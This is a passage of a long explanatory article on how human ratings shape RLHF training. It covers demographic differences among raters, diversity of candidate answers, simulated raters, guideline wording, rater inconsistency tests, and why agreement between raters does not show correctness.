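| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 56% |
| Black | White | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
| Black | White | Sensitive | +58% | 61% |
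| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | −41% | 37% |

The researchers estimated 70 differences, and only these seven were significant. All seven had p-values of 0.01 or lower, and chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one that low in 70 comparisons, so most of them are probably real. Politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, and Germans did not differ significantly from Americans on anything. A developer that balanced its panel only by country would have missed every difference in the table.

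Raters within the same group disagreed more than the table might suggest. Raters of the same answer gave different scores in 85% of cases, although this counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different scores. Krippendorff's alpha is a stricter measure, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 among liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters. Two women who read the same answer often disagreed about it, so one woman's rating could not safely be used to represent women's views.

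### Training on one group's ratings at a time

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings on each side. They used DPO and repeated each comparison on seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. The researchers found no significant spillover between traits. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

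Conservative and Black raters had given the answers *higher* marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their marks scored lower on it. One explanation is that when a rater generously credits a curt answer with emotional awareness, training does less to move the model away from curt answers.

The scoring model could also be responsible. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found that 23 other language models' ratings of texts tended to come closest to those of White, college-educated people. If GPT-4o-mini has a similar leaning, its scores would match White raters' idea of emotional awareness better than Black raters'. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, so gross errors are unlikely, but it is unclear whose standard of emotional awareness the experts and the model were applying. The comparison by ethnicity also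 rests on little data, since 138 Black participants rated five answers each, giving at most 690 ratings of any one quality.

The same experiment varied three things unrelated to who the raters were: the rating scale, the way disagreements between raters were handled, and the training method. For the training method, the experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each figure in the table is the gap in toxicity between the two options compared.

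| Choice | Lower toxicity | Higher toxicity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ratings | Women's | Men's | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points | Two points | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | Majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training method | DPO | GRPO | 0.139 |

Raters used only a five-point scale, and the researchers converted their ratings to three-point and two-point scales. Compared with an untrained model, the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, the three-point scale by 0.225, and the two-point scale by 0.198. The researchers therefore claim that five points work 22% better than two, but they discarded the neutral ratings for the two-point version, so it had less data as well as less detail.

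Of the ways to handle disagreement between raters, keeping every rating reduced toxicity most, by 0.242. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, using one rater's score by 0.146, and using only the answers on which all raters agreed by 0.039. Data volume explains part of the difference, because raters agreed fully on only about 15% of answers. It can't easily explain why averaging beat the majority vote, since both reduce each answer's ratings to a single label. If one rater in three finds an answer very toxic, that rating changes the average but not the majority vote.

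DPO's lead over GRPO was the largest gap. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. DPO reduced toxicity more, by 0.243, when they used toxicity ratings alone. GRPO may well do better with more data or a different reward, so this result is a poor guide to which method a large developer should use. But it shows that an engineer's choice of training method can change a model several times as much as replacing all the men in the pool with women.

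Ali and colleagues present their findings mainly as evidence that demographic diversity matters. Their results support that, but they more strongly support paying attention to how ratings are processed. The prompts concerned one topic on which men and women have an obvious reason to differ, so the gender gap could be smaller on ordinary requests. The models were small, and the raters came from two wealthy Western countries and included few conservatives or older people. The comparison did not include PPO, the method behind InstructGPT.

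### Preferences that the available answers hide

Ali's participants scored answers one at a time. Much RLHF data instead comes from choices between answers, and a choice can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, all raters must choose a secular one, and the comparisons won't show that they disagree.

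To find out how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of these and chose among four answers to each. One was a Llama model's usual answer. Of the other three, which the researchers had curated, two took opposite sides on a question of values and one was balanced.

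Most of these questions fell along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, participants' choices spread widely across both dimensions but were most concentrated near the middle.

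The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' average positions were secular and self-expressive. The area these averages covered contained only 41% of individual participants' positions. This leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose the Llama model's answer, so the 41% figure shows which values people favoured when they picked something else. It does not mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. Each participant also answered only about seven requests on each dimension, so some of the spread between people must be due to chance. The finding about the models is more secure. On average, when four answers were drawn from the same model in the usual way, at least one was traditional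 15% of the time, and at least one favoured survival values 30% of the time.

This limits what a model can learn from even a carefully chosen pool of raters. For PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, Kirk and colleagues recruited a demographically balanced group of raters, who judged answers from 21 models in conversations about values. Zhang and colleagues call PRISM the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. But when they used its answers to train models towards each of the four kinds of values, four standard methods, including DPO and GRPO, all worked poorly because the answers were too similar.

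To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", instead of drawing the four independently. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. All the training methods improved, and one model's answers under this instruction did better than answers drawn separately from 21 models.

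Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of about 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can study how opinions divide on a single request instead of inferring it from one person's choice. Raters explained their choice in writing in 44% of cases. A developer with its own panel can copy the cheapest part of this design. It can also check for the underlying problem before paying any raters, by seeing whether the candidate answers differ on anything that people disagree about.

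### Leanings that the raters did not supply

When a model's opinions resemble those of its raters, the raters may be the cause. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found support for this idea with OpinionQA, a test that compares language models' answers to survey questions with those of different social groups. According to the summary in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026), how well models represented a group varied with education, religion and socioeconomic status, and the opinions of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to those of groups that resembled the company's annotators.

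Several teams later found that models were closer to Western values and to left-leaning opinions. Others found that most models favour particular policies, but saw too little evidence to say that they hold one consistent ideology across subjects. The models' answers also vary less than people's, especially after instruction tuning. Williams and colleagues add that even studies that found models to be representative have often tested only a narrow range of groups.

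A model's opinions can resemble its raters' without having come from them. To find out whether tuning produced the resemblance, one has to examine the model before tuning. Occhipinti and colleagues did this with 11 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version. They compared the models' ratings of tweets, Reddit comments and workplace emails with 43,402 human ratings of the same texts.

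The researchers scored the match between two sets of ratings from 0 to 1, based on how many ratings would have to move, and how far along a five-point scale, to turn one set into the other. Base models already matched White raters more closely than Black raters, by 0.089 on average. Closing that gap would mean moving more than a third of the ratings by one point. After instruction tuning the gap was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. The gaps shrank further when the researchers adjusted for differences in how many people from each group had rated each text, though the groups mostly stayed in the same order.

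Across the three tasks combined, every model, base or tuned, was also closest to raters with a college education. If an instruction-tuned model's judgements resemble those of graduates, the graduates who rated it may therefore not be the cause. Tuning does change some leanings, as most base models matched the oldest raters best, while most tuned models matched the youngest. A young workforce could produce such a shift, but so could example answers written by other models, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

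Reward models raise the same problem, though it is harder to see. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it could bring leanings that guide training wherever the raters' comparisons give it little information. This is an inference from how reward models are built, and the results for base models don't test it. A developer could test it by training several reward models on identical comparisons, each from a different base model, and using them to score answers on subjects the comparisons didn't cover. If one preferred traditional answers and another secular ones, the raters could not have caused the difference.

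### Models in place of people

Some researchers hope to avoid recruiting human raters by telling a model to rate as, say, a Black woman would. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model rated the texts once without a demographic profile and again with profiles that gave one or two of gender, age, race and education. The researchers then checked whether the profile brought the model's ratings closer to those of real people in that group.

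Base models improved in 10 of 11 cases, but the average gain of 0.014 was small compared with the 0.077 by which they trailed tuned models. Of the 12 tuned models, which a developer would normally use, five improved, two did not change and five got worse. Model size didn't help.

The average change for tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles for White people and for men brought the models' ratings closer to those of the group, while profiles for Black people, Asian people and women moved them further away. The losses were largest for offensiveness. Compared with a prompt that didn't mention the group, asking for a Black rater's view lowered the match with actual Black raters by 0.074, and asking for a Black woman's view lowered the match with Black women by 0.087.

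The models exaggerated some differences between groups and produced others that were barely present in the human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but the profile for Black raters raised tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, but the profile for women raised ratings by 0.039. Politeness ratings could also shift in the wrong direction, as when Asian raters gave the emails lower ratings than average but the profile for Asian raters raised the models' ratings.

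Giving a model a demographic profile can also hide disagreement within a group. Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment that criticised old politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. The men all chose points near the middle of the scale. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one was in the middle and one found it very offensive. The average rating was the same for men and women. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", leaving 16% for all other ratings, although half the women had chosen one of those.

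Giving a model more than a one-line profile does not fully solve the problem. Williams and colleagues compared profiles with OpinionGPT, a set of models that others had trained on Reddit posts from groups such as Germans, conservatives and people over 30. Using 193 questions from the World Values Survey, they examined both the answers to each question and the links between answers. A simulated population could match the real level of support for each of two policies without showing that supporters of one tend to oppose the other. The models trained on Reddit came closer to people's answers on single questions, and the profiles did marginally better on the links, but neither reproduced the pattern of links found in people's answers.

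Simulated raters may still be useful for finding badly worded questions, but they are a poor substitute for real ones when the aim is to learn what a group thinks. The evidence is least favourable for minorities who are already hard to recruit to panels. Occhipinti's tests covered only three tasks in English, so the errors could differ elsewhere, but a developer cannot measure them without asking some real members of the group. Gordon and colleagues' jury-learning software has a firmer basis because it predicts a person's vote partly from real annotators' ratings.

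### The case for a plural pool

González Barman and colleagues argue for diverse raters on grounds of both truth and fairness. Their argument about truth comes from social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things. Knowledge is spread among people, social position affects what a person notices, and groups often notice a shared assumption only when somebody who doesn't share it joins. Primatologists, for example, long explained primate social hierarchies by what the males did, and the bias became apparent only after more women entered the field. A uniform group of raters could likewise share a mistake, and their agreement would make the ratings look reliable.

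The fairness argument is that a narrow group's expectations may produce answers that other people find unacceptable or useless. One might object that letting moral and political values into the process makes the results less objective. González Barman and colleagues answer by citing the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that nobody can keep such values out, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. She adds that a result can still be objective in other ways, for instance if it survives open discussion among people with different outlooks.

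That standard is harder to meet than it looks because raters usually work alone, so a developer can recruit a varied group and still have no discussion. Varied ratings may expose a disagreement, but somebody has to notice it and ask the raters for their reasons. Community Alignment takes a step in this direction by including raters' written explanations.

A sceptic can reply that the rater's identity matters little once the developer has written the guidelines and chosen how to process the ratings. The InstructGPT instructions described by González Barman and colleagues listed the protected groups and gave examples of harm. They rated a sentence on how people make pressure-cooker bombs as highly harmful, and a sentence defending Stalin's treatment of his enemies as potentially harmful. An admirer and an opponent of Stalin who both followed these instructions would give the sentence about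 him the same rating.

Ali's results support the sceptic's point about processing, since every technical choice in the toxicity table changed the models more than the raters' gender did. The experiment provides almost no evidence for the point about guidelines. Its participants saw a one-sentence definition of each quality and no worked examples, so it shows what happens when raters have a lot of freedom. Detailed guidelines would probably shrink the differences between groups, but Ali and colleagues did not vary the guidelines.

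Even where the sceptic is right, developers still have reason to consider who the raters are. Keeping every rating worked better than taking a majority vote because the raters disagreed, and a pool of like-minded people would have left less disagreement to preserve. And if the guidelines have more influence than the people who apply them, the case for pluralism is even stronger for the people who write the guidelines. González Barman and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and propose that a varied panel set the principles for the guidelines and review raters who appear to break them, with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a limit on which values count.

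They also suggest, less convincingly, that developers could ask some raters to judge from a liberal position and others from a leftist or conservative one. A liberal who plays a conservative has to guess what conservatives think, and may exaggerate the difference as the models did in Occhipinti's tests. Recruiting conservatives is safer. Asking all candidates about their values would be better still, because earlier studies cited by Occhipinti and colleagues found that a person's values or past ratings predict their judgements better than demographic labels do. A panel balanced only by age, gender and ethnicity could consist of people who agree about nearly everything the developer wanted to ask.

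## Writing instructions and testing whether the answers are stable

Raters answer questions that someone else wrote, and rewording a question can change their answers even when their opinions stay the same. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app, and it explains the usual steps. The chatbot's developer wants to know whether the explanation is harmful. The table shows four ways to ask raters this, adapted from Coyne's examples, with replies that a single rater could honestly give.

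| Wording | What the rater relies on | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does this answer break company policy on harm? | The policy | No, the policy bans only working attack code |
| Given what you know, would this answer help someone do damage? | Knowledge of software | Slightly, but any textbook has the same steps |
| Would most people here consider this answer harmful? | A sense of public opinion | Yes, most people would see it as hacking |
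| Should the system be able to give this answer? | A view of what ought to happen | Yes, because defenders need it |

None of these replies contradicts another. If the developer asks only "Is this harmful?", two raters who agree about everything may give opposite answers, which is the fragmentation Coyne warns of. One of Coyne's own sample wordings asks whether an output is offensive enough that the system should not be able to produce it, so a rater has to judge both how offensive the output is and how much offence is too much.

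In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately let raters decide what counted as harm. They had 100 people score the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. Raters placed everything else in between according to their own values and judgement. They tended to give high scores to prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime, and relatively low scores to those involving psychological or social harm. A guideline writer who wanted raters to treat psychological harm as seriously as physical harm would have had to instruct them to do so.

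### What developers have told their raters

Much of what outsiders know about recent guidelines comes from journalists, and Google's are among the best reported. In 2023, Google's raters were judging Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini. Fortune (2023) reports that they used six-point guidelines to decide whether an answer was helpful. One rater at Appen, a contracting company, compared the helpfulness and relevance of two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care.

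For some tasks, Google told raters to rely on their "current knowledge or quick web search" and did not require rigorous fact-checking, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Some raters had as little as three minutes. A rater who approved a plausible but false answer under those rules did the job correctly, because whoever wrote the rules had decided how much checking was needed.

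Google changed another rule in late 2024. Raters at GlobalLogic, another contractor, had been told to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, for instance in coding or mathematics, so a high rating was some evidence that the answer was correct. Android Authority, drawing on a TechCrunch report, describes new instructions not to skip these prompts. Under the new rule, someone who cannot tell whether a technical answer is correct could still rate it, and the score would not show this.

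Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian report on Google's raters, who had to choose the answer that best fitted guidelines that were changing too fast to apply consistently. Ratings from different weeks may therefore measure different things, even if the same people gave them.

Other companies' guidelines are far broader. Willison (2025) quotes Reuters on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, which set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Futurism also describes safety guidelines from a vendor, Surge AI, that *Inc.* magazine uncovered. They were last updated in July 2024 and cover subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence.

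The purpose of a rating can easily shift within a few lines of instructions. *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from the vendor Mercor, first tells raters that the project aims to learn which responses people prefer, and why. It then defines meeting human expectations as being "helpful, accurate, and safe". A rater who prefers a blunt or risky answer has to choose between reporting that preference and following the definition.

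### The discretion that remains

Even 200 pages of guidelines contain words that raters have to interpret. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the resulting freedom "alignment discretion". In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and three sensible principles apply: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. Raters can use these principles to justify different answers. One who cares least about reducing anxiety may choose an answer that sends the user to a doctor and mentions brain tumours, while one who cares most about it may choose an answer that tells the user to relax and sleep more.

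To measure this discretion, the researchers took pairs of answers from two public datasets. One was the harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, and the other was PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles, the statements that had started the public discussion in *Collective Constitutional AI*. For each principle separately, the model GPT-4o judged which answer fitted better, or that neither did. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three groups:

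- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, so the rater has no discretion.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some the other, so the rater must decide which matter more.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer, so the rater chooses for reasons that the principles do not cover.

Between 15% and 20% of pairs involved a conflict. More surprisingly, raters went against the consensus in 28.9% of consensus cases in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.4% of consensus cases when giving their overall preference, 14.0% when judging safety and 20.0% when judging helpfulness.

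Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. Anthropic's raters worked in 2022 and never saw these principles, and GPT-4o's reading of a principle may be wrong. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own readings of the principles. Two other capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, went against it in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases in Anthropic's data, so some of the raters' departures are probably reasonable differences of interpretation. The result is still a reason for developers not to assume that raters apply principles they were never given.

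When principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often the raters' choice agreed with each one, then ranked the principles using a method similar to chess ratings. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked near the top. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, though no principle won every time. Helpfulness probably ranked low because this part of the data was about avoiding harm. Someone who read the ranking as the raters' general values would be mistaking the instructions they were given for their own views.

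Reward models trained on these ratings ranked the principles much as the raters had, reversing the order of 14% to 21% of pairs. Of two language models trained with those reward models, one reversed 44% of pairs and the other 71%, and neither was closer to the raters' ranking than before training. The researchers tested the language models by asking them to choose between answers, but the training had changed how they write answers, so the test may miss what they learned.

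A guideline writer cannot remove discretion by adding principles. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles covers more cases but creates more conflicts, and that narrowing them to reduce conflicts leaves more cases uncovered. Ranking the principles and including worked examples of hard cases help. Both move the decision from the rater to the writer, who then has to defend it. Replacing the raters with a model does not remove discretion either. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, ask whether a model that labels text follows the definition in its instructions or one of its own.

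### From choosing answers to writing the standard

According to the investment firm Contrary Research, domain experts at Surge wrote the rubrics, while annotators compared responses and explained their choices. The experts therefore specified in advance what a good answer contains.

凤凰网's report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), based on interviews with more than 30 workers, explains why developers wanted this. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough for real work. A program can check code but not a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies spent billions of dollars on having professionals write detailed criteria. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote requests that a user might make, then an ideal answer to each, then an exhaustive list of what made it ideal. Each task took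 hours. Rubrics even covered taste, and one job advertisement sought an expert on the humour of North American adolescents who could explain jokes in clear, logical language.

When an expert compares two answers, the judgement directly concerns only that pair, but a rubric applies to every answer that a person or model later scores with it. Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for a question about eviction, with three points for stating the notice period, two for plain language and one for suggesting legal aid. An answer that states the notice period in dense jargon scores three, and so does a clear answer that suggests legal aid but omits the notice period. If the lawyer makes the notice period worth four points, the first answer always scores higher, no matter how many readers would have preferred the second.

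Rubrics also make the standard easier to inspect, because the criteria and their weights are in writing. But the people who write them don't set their own working conditions. The workers in the report knew their customer only as "the client" and often did not know what a project was for. One retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail, and the time allowed for each fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She used ChatGPT and Copilot to help, although the rules forbade it. A developer that pays for human expertise of this kind may therefore be getting some of the work from another model.

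### Ratings without a preference behind them

Better instructions help only if raters have a view to report. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't have one. The usual method assumes that every rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining ratings cancels out errors. Critics have mostly attacked the last assumption, but the paper questions the first two.

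The argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same policy question months apart, their answers on many issues were almost unrelated. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Other researchers showed that people form preferences on the spot. For example, people choose differently when the same treatment is described as having a 10% mortality rate instead of a 90% survival rate.

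Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, the public dataset of rated conversations. Each shows the scores out of 100 that one person gave the same reply on different occasions.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a reply to "Hello" | 25 |
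| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or carelessness about the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the user's words | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 1 |

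They propose asking raters again to tell these apart. A rater who contradicts an earlier rating of the same item may have no attitude towards it. If the rating changes when only the wording does, the rater probably formed the opinion while answering. If the order of two answers affects the choice, the rater may be taking the first acceptable one. They also propose checking whether a rater takes a consistent position on different items about the same value.

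None of these tests detects whether raters interpret a question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on, yet each can be perfectly consistent. Finding these differences requires interviews, or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same items.

### What repetition and rewording revealed

For the repetition test, the researchers searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 pairs, of which only 44 had the same prompt, reply and model. They classified each case by hand, asking among other things whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. Because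 the type of content helped guide the classification, this result supports the four categories less strongly than it appears to.

The 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. PRISM's raters also scored replies within whole conversations, so a greeting's score may partly reflect what else they had just read. Still, it is hard to think of a preference that would explain scoring the same polite "Hi there!" at both 10 and 100.

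The rewording test used seven pairs of similar prompts from PluriHarms. The researchers judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, yet 47 of the 281 pairs of scores for these prompts (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be clearly worse, and raters got the order wrong by more than 15 points in 31 of 392 cases (7.9%).

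The results for individual pairs show two different problems. In the reactor pair, the average score fell from 80 to 65 with the new wording, so a developer would have reached a different estimate of the harm. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, the averages were almost identical, at 48 and 49, which hid the fact that 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points.

It is debatable whether the software prompts are equivalent. One contains the phrase "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". In a different pair, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a statement of safe intent as a good reason to rate a prompt less harmful. By that standard, some raters who scored the software prompts differently were responding to the content. With only three supposedly equivalent pairs, one doubtful pair matters. A follow-up survey, with only 15 participants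 and two pairs, was too small to settle the question.

### The majority that changed

Removing inconsistent raters can raise the average harm score a developer collects. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm. For each rater, they compared the spread of scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that person's scores, and called raters with a relatively wide spread inconsistent. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half.

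They then simulated a small rating project by drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. The paper states that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix reports that 17 of the 150 prompts flipped when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters voted. The 18.6% matches the sum of the two, so removing inconsistent raters appears to have flipped only about 11%. Removing half the raters at random would probably flip some close votes too, but the paper does not report how many.

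The measure of inconsistency has a more serious weakness, which is that it can count careful ratings as inconsistent. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts with many levels of harm, so a careful rater who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a dangerous one 90 has a wider spread within that theme than someone who scores everything about privacy at 80. The "consistent" group may therefore include people who object to whole topics, which could also explain why its scores were higher. Repeating the same prompt would avoid this problem, but PluriHarms contains no repeats.

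Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, so their study does not show whether filtering would improve one. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

### Inattention, cost and noise

The simplest alternative explanation is that raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters handled clear-cut prompts sensibly. General carelessness should have affected those prompts too. This is good evidence that raters were not careless throughout, but weaker evidence against an occasional slip or a brief reversal of the scale. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out confusion about the scale in some cases.

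They answer the objection about cost by saying that a partial check is cheap. If five raters make 2,000 judgements each at 50 cents, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Rewording takes more skilled work than they allow for. They estimate two to four hours to write 1,000 pairs, which is 7 to 14 seconds a pair, but their own three pairs show how much care the job needs.

The researchers argue that rating errors are not random. If alarming vocabulary raises harm scores, more ratings of the same wording will make the wrong answer look more certain. Others might say that reward models already allow for noise and could use a better model of it. The researchers welcome this, but a better noise model would have to account for which features of the task cause errors, and repeated and reworded items could supply that information.

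### How many test items to plant

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. They also want at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, and for short jobs this minimum matters more than the percentage. A rater with 2,000 items gets 100 repeats at 5%, but one with 200 items gets only 10. For a batch of 200 comparisons per rater, a reasonable plan is:

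- **Repeats:** plant 20, showing 10 in the original order and 10 with the two answers swapped.
- **Rewordings:** prepare two versions of 20 to 30 items, and show each version to a random half of the raters.
- **An "unsure" option:** include it throughout and count how often raters use it on each item.

Suppose the developer expects raters to match their earlier choice on at least 15 of the 20 repeats. Someone choosing at random would pass about 2% of the time. A good rater who repeats 85% of their choices would fail about 7% of the time, so the developer should look more closely at a rater who fails before removing them. There are too few swapped items to judge one rater, but pooling them across all raters shows whether position affects choices.

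Results from different rewordings also need to be pooled, because even with 50 people seeing each version of an item, the share choosing an answer can easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance. The two versions must also ask for the same thing. "Is this response helpful?" can be reworded as "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy introduces a new criterion.

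Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating scores on a 100-point scale as consistent if they differ by up to 15 points and inconsistent if they differ by more than 30. For a five-point scale, they suggest treating a difference of one point as consistent and a difference of three or more as inconsistent.

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One rater often contradicts earlier choices, and others do not | Guessing, haste or confusion | Review the rater's work, then retrain the rater or give the ratings less weight |
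| Many raters contradict themselves on the same item | No real preference about it | Drop the item, or ask only whether the answer is acceptable |
| Repeats match, but rewording changes the result | Preferences formed from the wording | Ask about each quality separately, state which takes priority, and collect new ratings |
| Choices follow the position of the answers | Haste or fatigue | Randomise the order, allow more time and shorten sessions |
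| Obvious failures get high scores | Misunderstood task | Fix the instructions or the screen and collect new ratings |
| Ratings are stable, but raters disagree | Different values, or different readings of a word | Interview some raters, and keep the disagreement if they understood the question alike |

Before excluding raters for inconsistency, the developer should compare the average verdict with and without them. In PluriHarms, keeping only the raters labelled consistent would have made the group stricter about harm. A developer that filters raters this way changes whose values reach the model, even if it only meant to remove noise.

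## Checking whether ratings are correct

Repeating and rewording items can reveal unstable preferences, but not a rater who is consistently wrong. Where a question has a right answer, such as whether a date is accurate or a program works, somebody has to compare the ratings with that answer. This is expensive, so people may be tempted to measure agreement between raters instead.

### Why agreement is not correctness

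Suppose two raters check the same 100 answers and each marks 90 as correct. They agree on 84, which sounds reassuring. But if each had picked 90 answers at random, both would mark an answer correct 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and incorrect 1% of the time, so chance alone predicts 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

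kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is low because the raters each rejected ten answers but had only two rejections in common. The developer wanted to know which answers contain errors, and the raters barely agree on that.

Another correction, Gwet's AC1, assumes much less chance agreement when one verdict is very common. For the same ratings, it gives about 0.80. A developer that publishes an agreement figure should therefore name the measure and say how many answers each rater rejected. Neither measure shows whether the verdicts are correct. If both raters approved the same 90 answers, kappa would be 1 even if nine of those answers were false.

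Majority votes help only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time. If a confident tone misleads them so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 35% of the time. In the second case, all three agree on 28% of answers, and a developer that kept only those unanimous ratings would have a set in which 77% were wrong.

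Average accuracy over a whole batch can hide a decline on misleading answers. If raters are 70% accurate on 80 ordinary answers and 40% accurate on 20 misleading ones, taking the majority of three independent ratings raises overall accuracy from 64% to 70% but lowers accuracy on the misleading answers. Real raters who respond to the same misleading cue are not independent, so extra votes add less information than in this example.

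### Confident and longer answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how far a confident tone misleads people. They had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked each answer for seven kinds of error and were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. These are the results for factual errors, excluding refusals to answer.

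| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported an error in | Researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style that contained the most errors. The differences within the last column are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between the two columns is far too large for these limitations to explain.

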